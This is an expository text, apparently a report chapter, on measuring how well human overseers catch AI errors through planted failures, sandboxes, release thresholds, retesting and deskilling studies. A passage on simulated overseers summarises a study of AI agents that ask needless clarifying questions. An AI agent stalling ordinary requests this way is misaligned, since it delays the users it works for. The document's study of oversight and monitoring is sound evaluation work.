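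Suppose an AI selects people for a training course from two groups of 100 applicants each, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second meet the entry requirements. If the AI selects those 90, it treats all qualified applicants alike but accepts twice as many people from the first group. If it selects 45 from each group, the acceptance rates are equal, but it rejects 15 qualified people from the first group and accepts 15 unqualified people from the second. An overseer's objection to the first list counts as a hit if fairness means equal acceptance rates, but as a false alarm if fairness means treating qualified applicants alike.

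Testers should choose a definition before the test and explain why it suits the decision. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. If the people affected reasonably disagree about which definition to use, testers can report h and f under each.

Some parts of the task still have a correct answer. Testers can count whether the AI accepts twice as many people from one group, even if people disagree about whether that is fair. They can plant such a difference and record whether the overseer notices it, finds the relevant records and refers it to someone with authority to decide. They would have to show overseers batches of decisions, because nobody can see a difference between groups in a single rejection, and this makes the test much larger. If each batch contains 200 decisions, 59 independent trials require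 11,800 decisions.

For matters of professional judgement, testers often use a panel's opinion as the answer key, but the choice of panel can change the result. In the EduPanel study, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. Against these scores, the AI alone did better, with an average error of 0.55 points compared with 0.73 for the experts with AI help. Against the experts' own average from before they saw the AI, the assisted experts did better, with an error of 0.68 compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. This second reference favours the experts because they helped to create it. The comparison is approximate because the AI's figures cover 120 scores and the experts' only 86.

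Dong and colleagues repeated their analysis with five ways of setting the reference. The chance that a planted error aroused more suspicion than a correct score stayed at 77% or 78%, whereas the experts' improvement with AI help ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 points. The detection result is therefore much more robust than the estimate of the improvement. But they had discarded eight of their 34 planted errors, including cases where the experts' consensus was unclear, so the detection result applies to fairly clear-cut errors.

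Agreement between overseers is a poor substitute for an answer key. The experts' agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have become more accurate, or they may have just moved towards the same AI score. Experts can also agree on something false. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI flagged the mistake. A test that used the experts' consensus as its answer key would have counted the AI's correct warning as an error and rewarded any overseer who dismissed it.

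## Regulatory sandboxes and the use of test results in release decisions

After a hospital or software company has measured which errors its overseers catch, someone must decide whether the result is good enough to release the system. A regulator may judge the evidence, or may help plan the test long before any evidence exists. In the European Union, Article 57 of the AI Act provides for help with planning through regulatory sandboxes.

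### From application to exit report

Suppose a company with 20 employees has built software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such software as high-risk, so recruiters must be able to oversee the rankings. The company does not know what evidence an authority would accept that they can. It can apply to a national sandbox but does not have to.

The European Commission adopted common rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026. According to the recitals, reproduced on a Norwegian legal website in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), authorities choosing participants consider whether a project raises an unclear legal question, how much other companies could learn from the answer, whether the public would benefit, and how mature and innovative the proposal is. Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing, while others may have to cover the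 authority's costs. A ranking program much like its competitors could fail on novelty, but new safeguards for fundamental rights also count as innovative, so the company might be admitted for an unusual review screen even if its algorithm is ordinary.

The company and the authority then agree a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, the safeguards against risk and the support the authority will give. This is the best time to commit to an oversight test. The plan could specify that 30 recruiters will review 2,000 rankings, that 200 of these will wrongly place a qualified applicant near the bottom, and that the company will report detection, false alarm and correction rates. Neither Article 57 nor the recitals require an oversight test, and a plan to test only the algorithm's accuracy would also satisfy them.

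During testing, the authority supervises and gives guidance. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, an unofficial edition of the amended article, says this guidance covers how effective measures against risk are. Review by recruiters is such a measure, so an authority could reasonably ask how well it works. If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation. The company remains liable for any damage to third parties, but authorities will not fine it for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith.

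At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of what the company successfully completed. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that carry out some of these assessments) must take the documents positively into account, to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

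However, an exit report is not an approval and does not create a legal presumption that the system complies. It becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so an employer considering the software may learn that it went through a sandbox but not that recruiters missed half the planted errors.

### Personal data and tests in real conditions

The company wants to test its recruiters on real applications from past years. Article 59 of the Act allows sandbox participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for certain systems. These must serve a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. A hospital's diagnostic tool could qualify, but software for private employers probably could not.

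Even a system in one of these areas has to meet strict conditions. The data must be necessary for meeting one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be insufficient for that purpose. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so a hospital could argue that only real records contain the rare combinations of illnesses it needs to test its clinicians on. It would have to keep the records in an isolated environment, limit access to authorised people, and delete the data when its participation or the retention period ends. The test also must not lead to decisions that affect the people in the records. This protects patients, but it also means clinicians will know that their answers won't affect them.

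Testers who want to know whether recruiters notice ethnic bias need data on applicants' ethnicity, which is especially sensitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows providers and deployers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It is less clear whether this covers testing recruiters' ability to notice bias.

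Article 60 covers testing in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people with the necessary authority must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the AI's outputs.

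Oversight is a safeguard for the test, but nobody is required to measure how well it works. Measuring it with planted failures would be awkward, because the company would have to give real applicants rankings it knew were wrong. It could avoid this by adding fictional applicants to the list, much as airports add artificial threats to X-ray images of harmless bags.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

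The Omnibus amended several of these rules in July 2026, but left Article 59 as it was:

| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes | In operation by 2 August 2026 | In operation by 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandbox | The European Data Protection Supervisor may run one for EU institutions | The Commission's AI Office may also run one for the systems it supervises |
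| Testing in real conditions outside a sandbox | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Also AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices; member states may allow it for vehicles, aircraft and machinery |
| High-risk requirements, including human oversight | From 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
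| Staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers must ensure a sufficient level | They must support its development but need not guarantee any particular level |

If the company's country opens a sandbox only at the deadline, the company will have four months before the high-risk requirements apply to hiring software. That is probably too little time to apply for a place in the sandbox, agree a plan, run a test with recruiters and fix the problems it reveals.

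The AI Office can choose whether to set up the EU-level sandbox. It is for systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The company could not use it if its software runs on another developer's model.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the new framework for testing in real conditions applies from 2 August 2026. For vehicles, aircraft and machinery, member states that allow such testing must adopt most of Article 60's conditions, but not the requirement that outputs can be reversed and disregarded. The regulation gives no reason for the omission. One possible reason is that nobody can undo a turn a vehicle has already made. If so, the test should measure whether the person can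 take over in time.

Spain was the only EU member state with a running AI regulatory sandbox in August 2025, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's research note for the European Parliament. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not said what they would do, which leaves one of the 27 member states unaccounted for. More sandboxes may have opened since. Spain's began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on the experience. Marcelin reports no measurements of what the people overseeing those systems caught.

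Marcelin also warns that authorities may have unequal resources and that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. An authority that insisted on testing recruiters could lose companies to one that accepted a user manual, unless the common rules required both authorities to ask for the same evidence.

### British sandboxes for medicine and finance

The second phase of the UK's AI Airlock attracted 51 applications, of which the MHRA accepted seven. It chose products that raised three regulatory problems: AI whose function drifts beyond its stated purpose, AI that analyses laboratory samples, and the control and monitoring of updates. The products were therefore partly case studies for the regulator, and the programme produces recommendations for new guidance as well as advice to developers.

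The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase independently and found that participants were highly satisfied with its methods and the opportunity for open discussion. They most often asked for clearer guidance based on the findings. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of how well a regulator runs workshops, but it does not show whether the products became safer. The UK health department is funding a third phase for three years from April 2026, and a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare will influence its priorities.

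The Airlock discussed human oversight more than it measured it. The TORTUS and NHS England projects tested software without establishing which errors clinicians caught. In a workshop on DeepX AI, a skin-cancer triage tool, participants considered whether the manufacturer could gradually reduce how often a clinician has to confirm the AI's output. They also discussed using review time and the extent of edits as indirect signs of attention. Both are easy to record, but neither measures how often clinicians catch errors, since a clinician can spend two minutes improving a note's grammar and still miss a wrong dose.

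Financial regulators have more experience with sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started the first one, for new financial technology, in 2016, and Marcelin cites studies suggesting that such schemes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment. The FCA now has schemes for AI as well, including the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and computing power for early experiments, and AI Live Testing, which supports firms ready to try a system in the market. A bank could use Live Testing to find out how often its staff correct bad advice from an AI system, but it does not have to publish a detection rate to take part.

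### Simulated-use tests of medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices already test how people use their products before they reach the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the method in its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein, these include setting the dose and responding to an alarm for a blocked tube.

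People from each group of intended users then receive the kind of training that users will normally get and perform these tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. Observers record errors, near misses and difficulties without helping, and afterwards ask the participants what went wrong. The manufacturer traces each serious problem to its cause and decides whether to change the design.

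The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group. If a design fault affects one user in five, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will reveal it. If it affects one in ten, the chance is about 79%. But even if all 15 users succeed, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 82%. The method is good at finding bad controls and confusing screens, but a test of this size is too small to show that clinicians catch nearly all dangerous errors. The FDA does not set a pass mark and instead expects the manufacturer to examine why each error happened and how serious it could be.

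Reviewing an AI scribe's draft for a wrong dose fits the definition of a critical task. A manufacturer could therefore add planted failures to a simulated-use test without needing a new kind of study. It would have to word the instructions carefully, because a participant told to "find the wrong dose" no longer has to notice that something is wrong. The test would also need far more drafts than a pump test needs alarms, because most of the drafts have to be correct.

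### Checklists and experiments as proof of compliance

The AI Act does not settle whether companies need this kind of evidence. The cheaper alternative is the kind of checklist Langer and colleagues describe, with items such as training and a stop button. An auditor can go through it in an afternoon, and every company faces the same questions.

An oversight arrangement can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be ineffective. Participants in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues were warned about the limits of the automatic checks but missed most of the silent defects. A checklist would also have recorded that the Polish employment advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but not that managers discouraged them from doing so. Adding items on workload and management would help, but Langer and colleagues point out that the list could grow without end.

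While the Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised controlled trials in the conformity assessment of high-risk systems, to test whether people can use good advice and correct bad advice. It argues that lawmakers wrongly assumed that developers always design AI systems so that human oversight works. It opposes putting a system into use in its current form if oversight cannot prevent the system's biases. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* similarly proposes that public agencies show evidence for their form of oversight before they adopt an algorithm. The final Act does not require the trials that the article called for.

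The main objection is the amount of work. To support a detection rate of 95%, a company needs at least 59 planted failures for each type of error, or 177 for three dangerous types. If one output in ten contains a planted failure, overseers have to review 1,770 outputs, which takes 59 hours at two minutes each. The real figure would be higher if each person saw several of the failures, and the company also needs someone who can design and analyse the study. A supplier could probably do this once, but it would be a heavy burden for each of its hundred customers.

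Test results may also fail to transfer to other settings. Recruiters in a large firm's quiet office may catch errors that a shop manager misses when reviewing applications between customers. Langer and colleagues add that one experiment may not be enough to answer even a single design question, such as which explanation helps overseers most, and that regulators may need reviews that combine many studies.

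As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when the checklist does not give a clear enough answer. This would save money, but it would miss arrangements that look clearly satisfactory on paper and fail in practice. It would be safer to base the decision on the possible harm. If a missed error could seriously injure someone or deprive them of a job, the supplier should test representative overseers whatever the checklist shows. Each customer could then use the checklist to see whether its own staff, screens and workload match those in the test, and run a smaller test if they do not.

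Technical standards could decide the matter in practice. In 2025 Langer and colleagues mentioned two that were still in preparation: a trustworthiness framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the international ISO/IEC 42105, then at the committee stage. When the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026, it cited delayed standards as a main reason.

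A company that follows a harmonised European standard (one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the standard on oversight requires only training records and a stop button, a company could be presumed compliant even though its overseers miss most failures. If it requires detection and correction rates, experiments will become the normal way to show compliance. Until there is such a standard, a small company cannot be sure that its evidence is enough, which is a good reason to apply for a sandbox.

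### What a release threshold should specify

A limit such as "clinicians must catch 90% of errors" leaves out most of what a hospital needs to decide. The starting point should be the harm it is willing to accept. If e is the rate of dangerous errors in the AI's output and T is the highest rate the hospital will accept after checking, the share that clinicians notice and repair must be at least

1 − T/e

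Suppose a scribe makes 20 dangerous errors in 10,000 notes and the hospital will accept two. Clinicians then have to notice and repair 90% of the errors. They would have to repair 95% if the scribe made 40 errors, and 60% if it made five. If clinicians also introduce dangerous errors, the hospital first has to subtract the rate of those errors from T.

The threshold must also allow for chance. If clinicians repair 27 of 30 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%, but the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 76%, assuming independent trials. If the true rate were 76%, nearly five dangerous errors in 10,000 notes would remain. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the hospital needs 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one.

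The hospital could write the whole threshold down before the test as follows:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| System and use | This version of the scribe, with the current review screen, for telephone calls |
| Overseers | The doctors and nurses who will sign the notes, after the standard training |
| Dangerous errors | Evidence at 95% confidence that they notice and repair at least 90% |
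| Harm from checking | At most one correct note in 1,000 spoiled, and none dangerously |
| Weakest results | Separate figures for each type of error, and for patients who need an interpreter |
| Time | Repairs finished before the prescription or referral leaves the hospital |
| Consequence of failure | No use on telephone calls until a redesigned version passes with new planted errors |

Requiring new errors prevents the supplier from adjusting the scribe or the training to the cases that clinicians missed. Someone who does not profit from the release should make the decision and record any reason for accepting a result below the limit.

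MHRA stresses that thresholds should reflect clinical importance as well as statistics. With enough notes, a hospital could show that a fall in detection from 92% to 91% was not due to chance, although it might not affect patients. A small test could easily miss a fall to 75%, which would affect them. Thresholds should also take account of current practice. Some of the Airlock's experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. Participants therefore preferred to combine the frequency of errors with their severity.

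### When an update needs a new test

Hospitals and suppliers cannot repeat a full oversight test after every small repair, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat one after updates or staff changes. The size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether to repeat the test. The MHRA found that the same change can matter in one product and not in another. For example, if clinicians no longer had to confirm DeepX AI's outputs, the risk could change considerably even if the model stayed the same.

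An improvement in an AI's performance is also a reason to test human oversight again, because people may catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors. PANProfiler, software that analyses images of bowel-cancer tissue, went from version 1.0 to 1.1 during the Airlock. The new version performed better while its purpose and risk class stayed the same, and current guidance is unclear about when such an update counts as insignificant.

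EU law gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to the design of existing high-risk AI systems. If a company has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new requirements apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A company might therefore keep an old review screen that hides errors, or describe a major change as a minor one.

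A better approach is to agree in advance which changes need which evidence. Manufacturers can do this in a predetermined change control plan. NHS England's plan for its hospital summaries covers changes to the instructions, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring, and blocks any change that fails its acceptance checks. A draft UK regulation would give such plans a legal basis, except for the lowest-risk devices, whose makers need no outside approval.

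An oversight test could be one of those checks. If the underlying model is new, the hospital should run the full set of planted failures, because nobody knows how the model's errors will differ. After a change to the drug list, it could repeat the tests with planted medication errors and a small sample of the rest. A new review screen or a move to reviewers from another profession requires a test with the people who will do the checking, even if the AI is identical. A few new doctors with the usual training would need only a short session of their own. Several minor updates can also add up, so the hospital should compare each new version with the one its clinicians last tested, not just with the previous version.

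## What short tests cannot show about oversight over months and years

A hospital that repeats its oversight test after every important update can still miss changes in its staff. Clinicians who caught 80% of the planted errors in March may sign notes much faster by the following March, even if the AI scribe and the screen have not changed. A short test measures one group of people at one time, and several processes can change the result afterwards.

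### How oversight changes after release

Clinicians who are new to an AI scribe replay calls because they don't know where it goes wrong. After 500 accurate notes, they have good reason to replay fewer, and they may stop without deciding to. A night's sleep restores the attention people lose during a session, but it does not weaken their belief that the scribe is nearly always right.

Skills can also fade when people stop using them. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more work a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills at all. Fading skill affects whether a clinician who looks for an error recognises it, while familiarity affects whether they look. A warning might restore careful reading within a day, but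 a doctor who has forgotten what a full examination should include needs practice.

Staff and workloads change even if people's habits don't. If a fifth of the clinicians leave each year, about half of those who took the test will still be there after three years. If managers use the time the scribe saves to book more patients, clinicians will have less time per note than they did in the test.

Over months or years, the supplier may change the AI's model, the software around it, the information it receives or its settings, and a change to one can affect the others. Participants in a February 2026 workshop, described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, warned that a series of small changes to wording or workflow could gradually alter how much clinicians use their own judgement.

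Members of techUK, a UK technology trade association, have pointed out that people also find new purposes for a product. Clinicians who were tested on visit notes might start using the scribe to draft letters to insurers, where different errors matter. New features can also change what a product is used for. Numan, which has an AI system for people losing weight, took part in the Airlock's second phase. According to MHRA, workshop participants thought that several features, each low-risk alone, together made the product look like a medical device. These included long-term memory and advice tailored to a patient's condition. If a product changes in this way, the hospital may not have assigned anyone to oversee it as a medical device.

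### What the Airlock's conclusion rests on

After the Airlock's second phase, MHRA concluded that treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate, because people may check less as they get used to a reliable product. *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), a shorter MHRA statement, says more firmly that oversight "cannot be treated as static".

The evidence is weaker than either wording suggests. TORTUS's scribe achieved a precision score of 0.989 out of 1 in real use, which shows that it was reliable enough for people to relax but doesn't show whether they did. The other evidence is expert opinion from the February workshop, where participants discussed NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays and questioned whether clinicians' review would remain an effective safeguard as they became more confident in the tool. Participants attributed any weakening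 of review to the combination of the system, the clinical environment and the pressure of work, rather than to individual clinicians. They also thought that manufacturers should design products to support real checking. The workshop report is not an MHRA policy position, and neither piece of evidence comes from measuring the same reviewers early and late.

The conclusion is still a sensible precaution, because a hospital can start checking for decline without knowing its exact rate. But it cannot use the Airlock's findings to decide whether to retest after three months or three years. For that, it would need studies that follow people over time.

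### Doctors who use AI regularly

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for long-term studies of oversight because hospitals record each examination and its result. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancer. An AI system can mark possible polyps on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

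*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. In the second period the doctors also performed colonoscopies with AI, which was assigned by examination date, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change.

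Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so one careless doctor is unlikely to explain it. However, the researchers did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI or compare them with similar centres that had not adopted it. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Three months is also short compared with a career, although the researchers speak of "long-term AI use".

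Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis:

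| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but neither group performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because three doctors with low rates performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The other four doctors' rate barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. A hospital that tracked only its overall rate could mistake a change in who did the examinations for a change in skill.

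The Norwegian result conflicts less with the Polish one than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study cannot rule out a decline of about five percentage points. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

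The studies also asked different questions. Budzyń and colleagues observed doctors who still used AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues observed doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, and cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. If doctors carry that habit into unassisted examinations but drop it once the AI is removed, that would explain both results. The Polish decline would then be mainly a change in how doctors look, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

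Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a harmful effect of AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI were of better quality, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

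A much larger American study compared 269 doctors at 42 veterans' facilities equipped with AI to 547 doctors at 97 control facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI significantly increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. Patients can benefit from this even if the same doctors would do worse without the device, so the gain doesn't show whether they lost skill.

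All these studies measure how often doctors find something in a patient. That ability matters for oversight, because a doctor who cannot find a polyp alone will not notice when the AI misses one. But a test of oversight would also need to record how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes in their first month of using it and again in their twelfth.

### Artificial overseers

A simulated overseer can make thousands of decisions overnight, so testers might use one instead of following people for years. Two studies from 2026 are useful for judging whether this would work, although neither is presented as a forecast of how people will behave over such a period.

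#### Reliance fitted to nine data points

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimated how accurate an AI must be for nurses to use it safely. The basic formula is

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Reliance is the share of decisions in which the person follows the AI. Tajima assumed that it depends on the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. To estimate the effect of accuracy, he used nine average results from three experiments with 3,502 people. The participants were online workers who predicted, with an AI's help, whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and none of them was working as a nurse.

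In the fitted line, reliance rose by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in accuracy, and the line explained about a third of the variation among the nine results. Tajima set the effects of experience and complexity from theory because nine results were too few to estimate them. The simulation then produced 270,000 decisions. For a new nurse with a complex task, the AI had to be about 89% accurate (interval 88% to 90%) to keep errors below 10%.

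That interval looks precise because the formula gives nearly the same answer whatever the dating experiments found. It would require 90% accuracy if people followed the AI every time and 87.5% if they followed it 80% of the time. Running more simulated decisions adds no information about people. The formula also assumes that nurses accept wrong advice as often as right advice, so it leaves out their ability to tell the two apart, which an oversight test is meant to measure.

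The simulation does not model how long a nurse has used the AI. Some of its nurses have ten years' nursing experience, which makes them rely on the AI less, but ten years of using the same AI could make them rely on it more. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says that researchers still need to test the model against real nurses' behaviour.

#### An overseer with changing trust

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) simulates an overseer whose trust changes. The paper studies AI agents that ask needless questions. In one example, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, although only one is addressed to Sam. A rule-based program with access to the correct answer decided whether an overseer should intervene. In the evaluation, the simulated overseer had limited attention, so it watched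 only some of the agent's tasks and chose more of them from the types on which it trusted the agent less.

One of the researchers and an independent annotator checked the program's verdicts on 60 tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the researcher's agreement with the program was 0.93 and the independent annotator's was 0.90. The independent annotator's score was 0.79 before they corrected three wrong key presses. Both people's verdicts also supported the finding that a technical fix to the agent greatly reduced the need for intervention.

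Nobody checked whether real people's trust rises and falls as the simulated overseer's does. The results from this part of the simulation also varied widely between runs. The researchers measured the overseer's burden by counting the tasks it watched, with extra weight for interventions. The fix reduced this burden by 73% in one run, but by anywhere from 45% to 95% across 1,000 runs with different random starting points.

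In another run, the overseer intervened in none of the 200 tasks after the fix, compared with 65 before. The agent still failed in 17 tasks, all of which the overseer had left unwatched. A hospital that tracked only how often clinicians intervene could mistake a drop in interventions for a better scribe, because the count falls both when the scribe improves and when the reviewer gets worse.

#### Language models in place of reviewers

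A language model, rather than a fixed rule, could play the reviewer, but its mistakes would have to resemble a person's. The models in the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues rejected nearly all the bad recommendations, whereas the teaching experts studied by Dong and colleagues missed more than half of the planted errors. The tasks are too different to compare directly. However, all of those experts also initially accepted the false statement about DNA that the AI flagged, so people can share a mistake that a model does not make.

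Participants in the Airlock workshop were also concerned that a model may share blind spots with the AI system it evaluates. A simulated reviewer might therefore miss different errors than a person would, and its overall detection rate could match the clinicians' by coincidence. Researchers would have to give people and models the same cases and compare which errors each misses. They would also have to check whether the model becomes less careful after months of sound notes. Instructing it to act complacent would not test this, because the instruction would determine the result.

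#### Agreement today and behaviour in two years

The annotators in the agent study answered "Should someone intervene here?" To forecast oversight over years, a simulation also has to predict whether anyone will be looking. Suppose two simulated overseers judge notes exactly as clinicians do, so both pass a check against human verdicts, but one reads 1% fewer notes each month than the month before and the other 5% fewer. After a month they read 99% and 95% of the notes, and a short test would hardly distinguish them. After two years they read 79% and 29%.

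A better check would be to fit the simulation to records from a real hospital team's first three months with an AI scribe, then compare its predictions with the results of planted-error tests over the next nine months. Researchers would then repeat this at another hospital, because a simulation with several adjustable settings can fit almost any single decline.

### Partial remedies

Each way of following oversight after release covers some of the changes and leaves out others:

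| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of a year or more, with comparison clinics | Less checking and fading skill among the people in the trial | The effects of later staff, later versions and new purposes |
| Planted failures in live work | Falling detection, whether from familiarity, workload or new staff | The cause of the fall, and errors or uses that the testers did not include |
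| Periodic work without the AI | Fading skill, and newcomers who never learned the task | Less checking when the AI is on |
| Retest after an update | Errors that people miss with the new version or screen | Gradual changes between updates |
| Sampling how people use the AI | New purposes | Whether people catch errors in the new work |

Longer trials are the best way to study what causes detection to fall, provided some clinics start using the AI later than others. Researchers can then compare clinics at the same time of year and see whether detection falls only where staff have the AI. Long trials also lose participants. If the least careful clinicians leave, the average detection rate may rise even though everyone who stays gets worse, so researchers should also report each person's results.

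Planting errors after release, as airport screening does with artificial threats, requires fewer assumptions because the errors appear in real work. But a hospital needs many of them to notice a decline. If the errors are independent, it needs about 82 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that clinicians catch, and about 290 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. Forty clinicians who each see two planted errors every three months would be about enough to detect the larger fall but not the smaller one.

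Planting errors probably also changes what the hospital is measuring. Clinicians who know that planted errors may appear, and hear about those they missed, have a reason to keep checking. That is good for patients, but the result only describes oversight with the programme in place, so the hospital can't assume that detection will stay the same if it stops planting errors to save money.

Doctors could write a few notes each month without AI, and reviewers could compare them with the recordings. This would give doctors practice and measure how well they write notes unaided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations preserve people's skills in their field, rotate staff to protect their attention, and train them to recognise fatigue. These proposals are plausible, but they come from a position paper, and a hospital would still have to find out how much practice is enough. The practice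 should begin early, because workshop participants pointed out that returning to work without AI may become unrealistic once staffing and routines depend on it.

A hospital that retests its clinicians after an AI update can misjudge why the results changed. If clinicians caught 80% of planted errors a year ago and catch 65% with the new version, the new version may have made errors harder to see, or the clinicians may have become less careful during the year. The hospital can tell which by giving half the clinicians the old version and half the new one on the same day. Both groups should see some planted errors of the same kinds as last year, but in new notes so that nobody recognises them.

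Workshop participants also suggested watching for a fall in review time or in the number of comments that clinicians send. Clinicians may spend less time because they have stopped checking or because they have become better at it, so a hospital that sees such a fall can plant more errors to find out which is true.

### Harm without an event

All these measures work best when a person can catch a specific error, such as a wrong dose in a particular note. Some harms are visible only as a change in a rate. If the Polish decline was real, about 60 more of every 1,000 similar patients went home without the doctor finding an adenoma. Each of those examinations could have looked normal and set off no alarm, and any cancer might not appear until years later.

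The doctors would have had trouble noticing the decline themselves. A doctor who performed 100 unassisted colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 100 after would find adenomas in about 28 patients in the first group and about 22 in the second. A doctor whose ability had not changed would see a drop at least that large about one time in five by chance. Detecting the decline requires combining many doctors' results and comparing them with figures from before the AI arrived.

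The same could happen with a scribe that records slightly less of what patients say about their home lives. A clinician could reasonably approve every note, because no single omission is serious. After two years, the hospital might be referring fewer people to social services, even though nobody made an identifiable mistake. Planted failures wouldn't reveal this, because nobody could say which note should have been rejected.

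Rules for monitoring products after release can have the same gap. According to MHRA, current UK requirements assume that changes in a medical device's performance are separate and detectable, and regulators typically act after identifiable incidents. Some AI systems may change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe. To catch a slow harm, a hospital has to choose before release which rates it will track, record them while staff still work without the AI, and decide how large a fall will trigger an investigation. It also has to assign the tracking to someone who sees the combined figures, because the clinicians who approve individual notes do not see them.

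## What tests of one system cannot show about systemic risk

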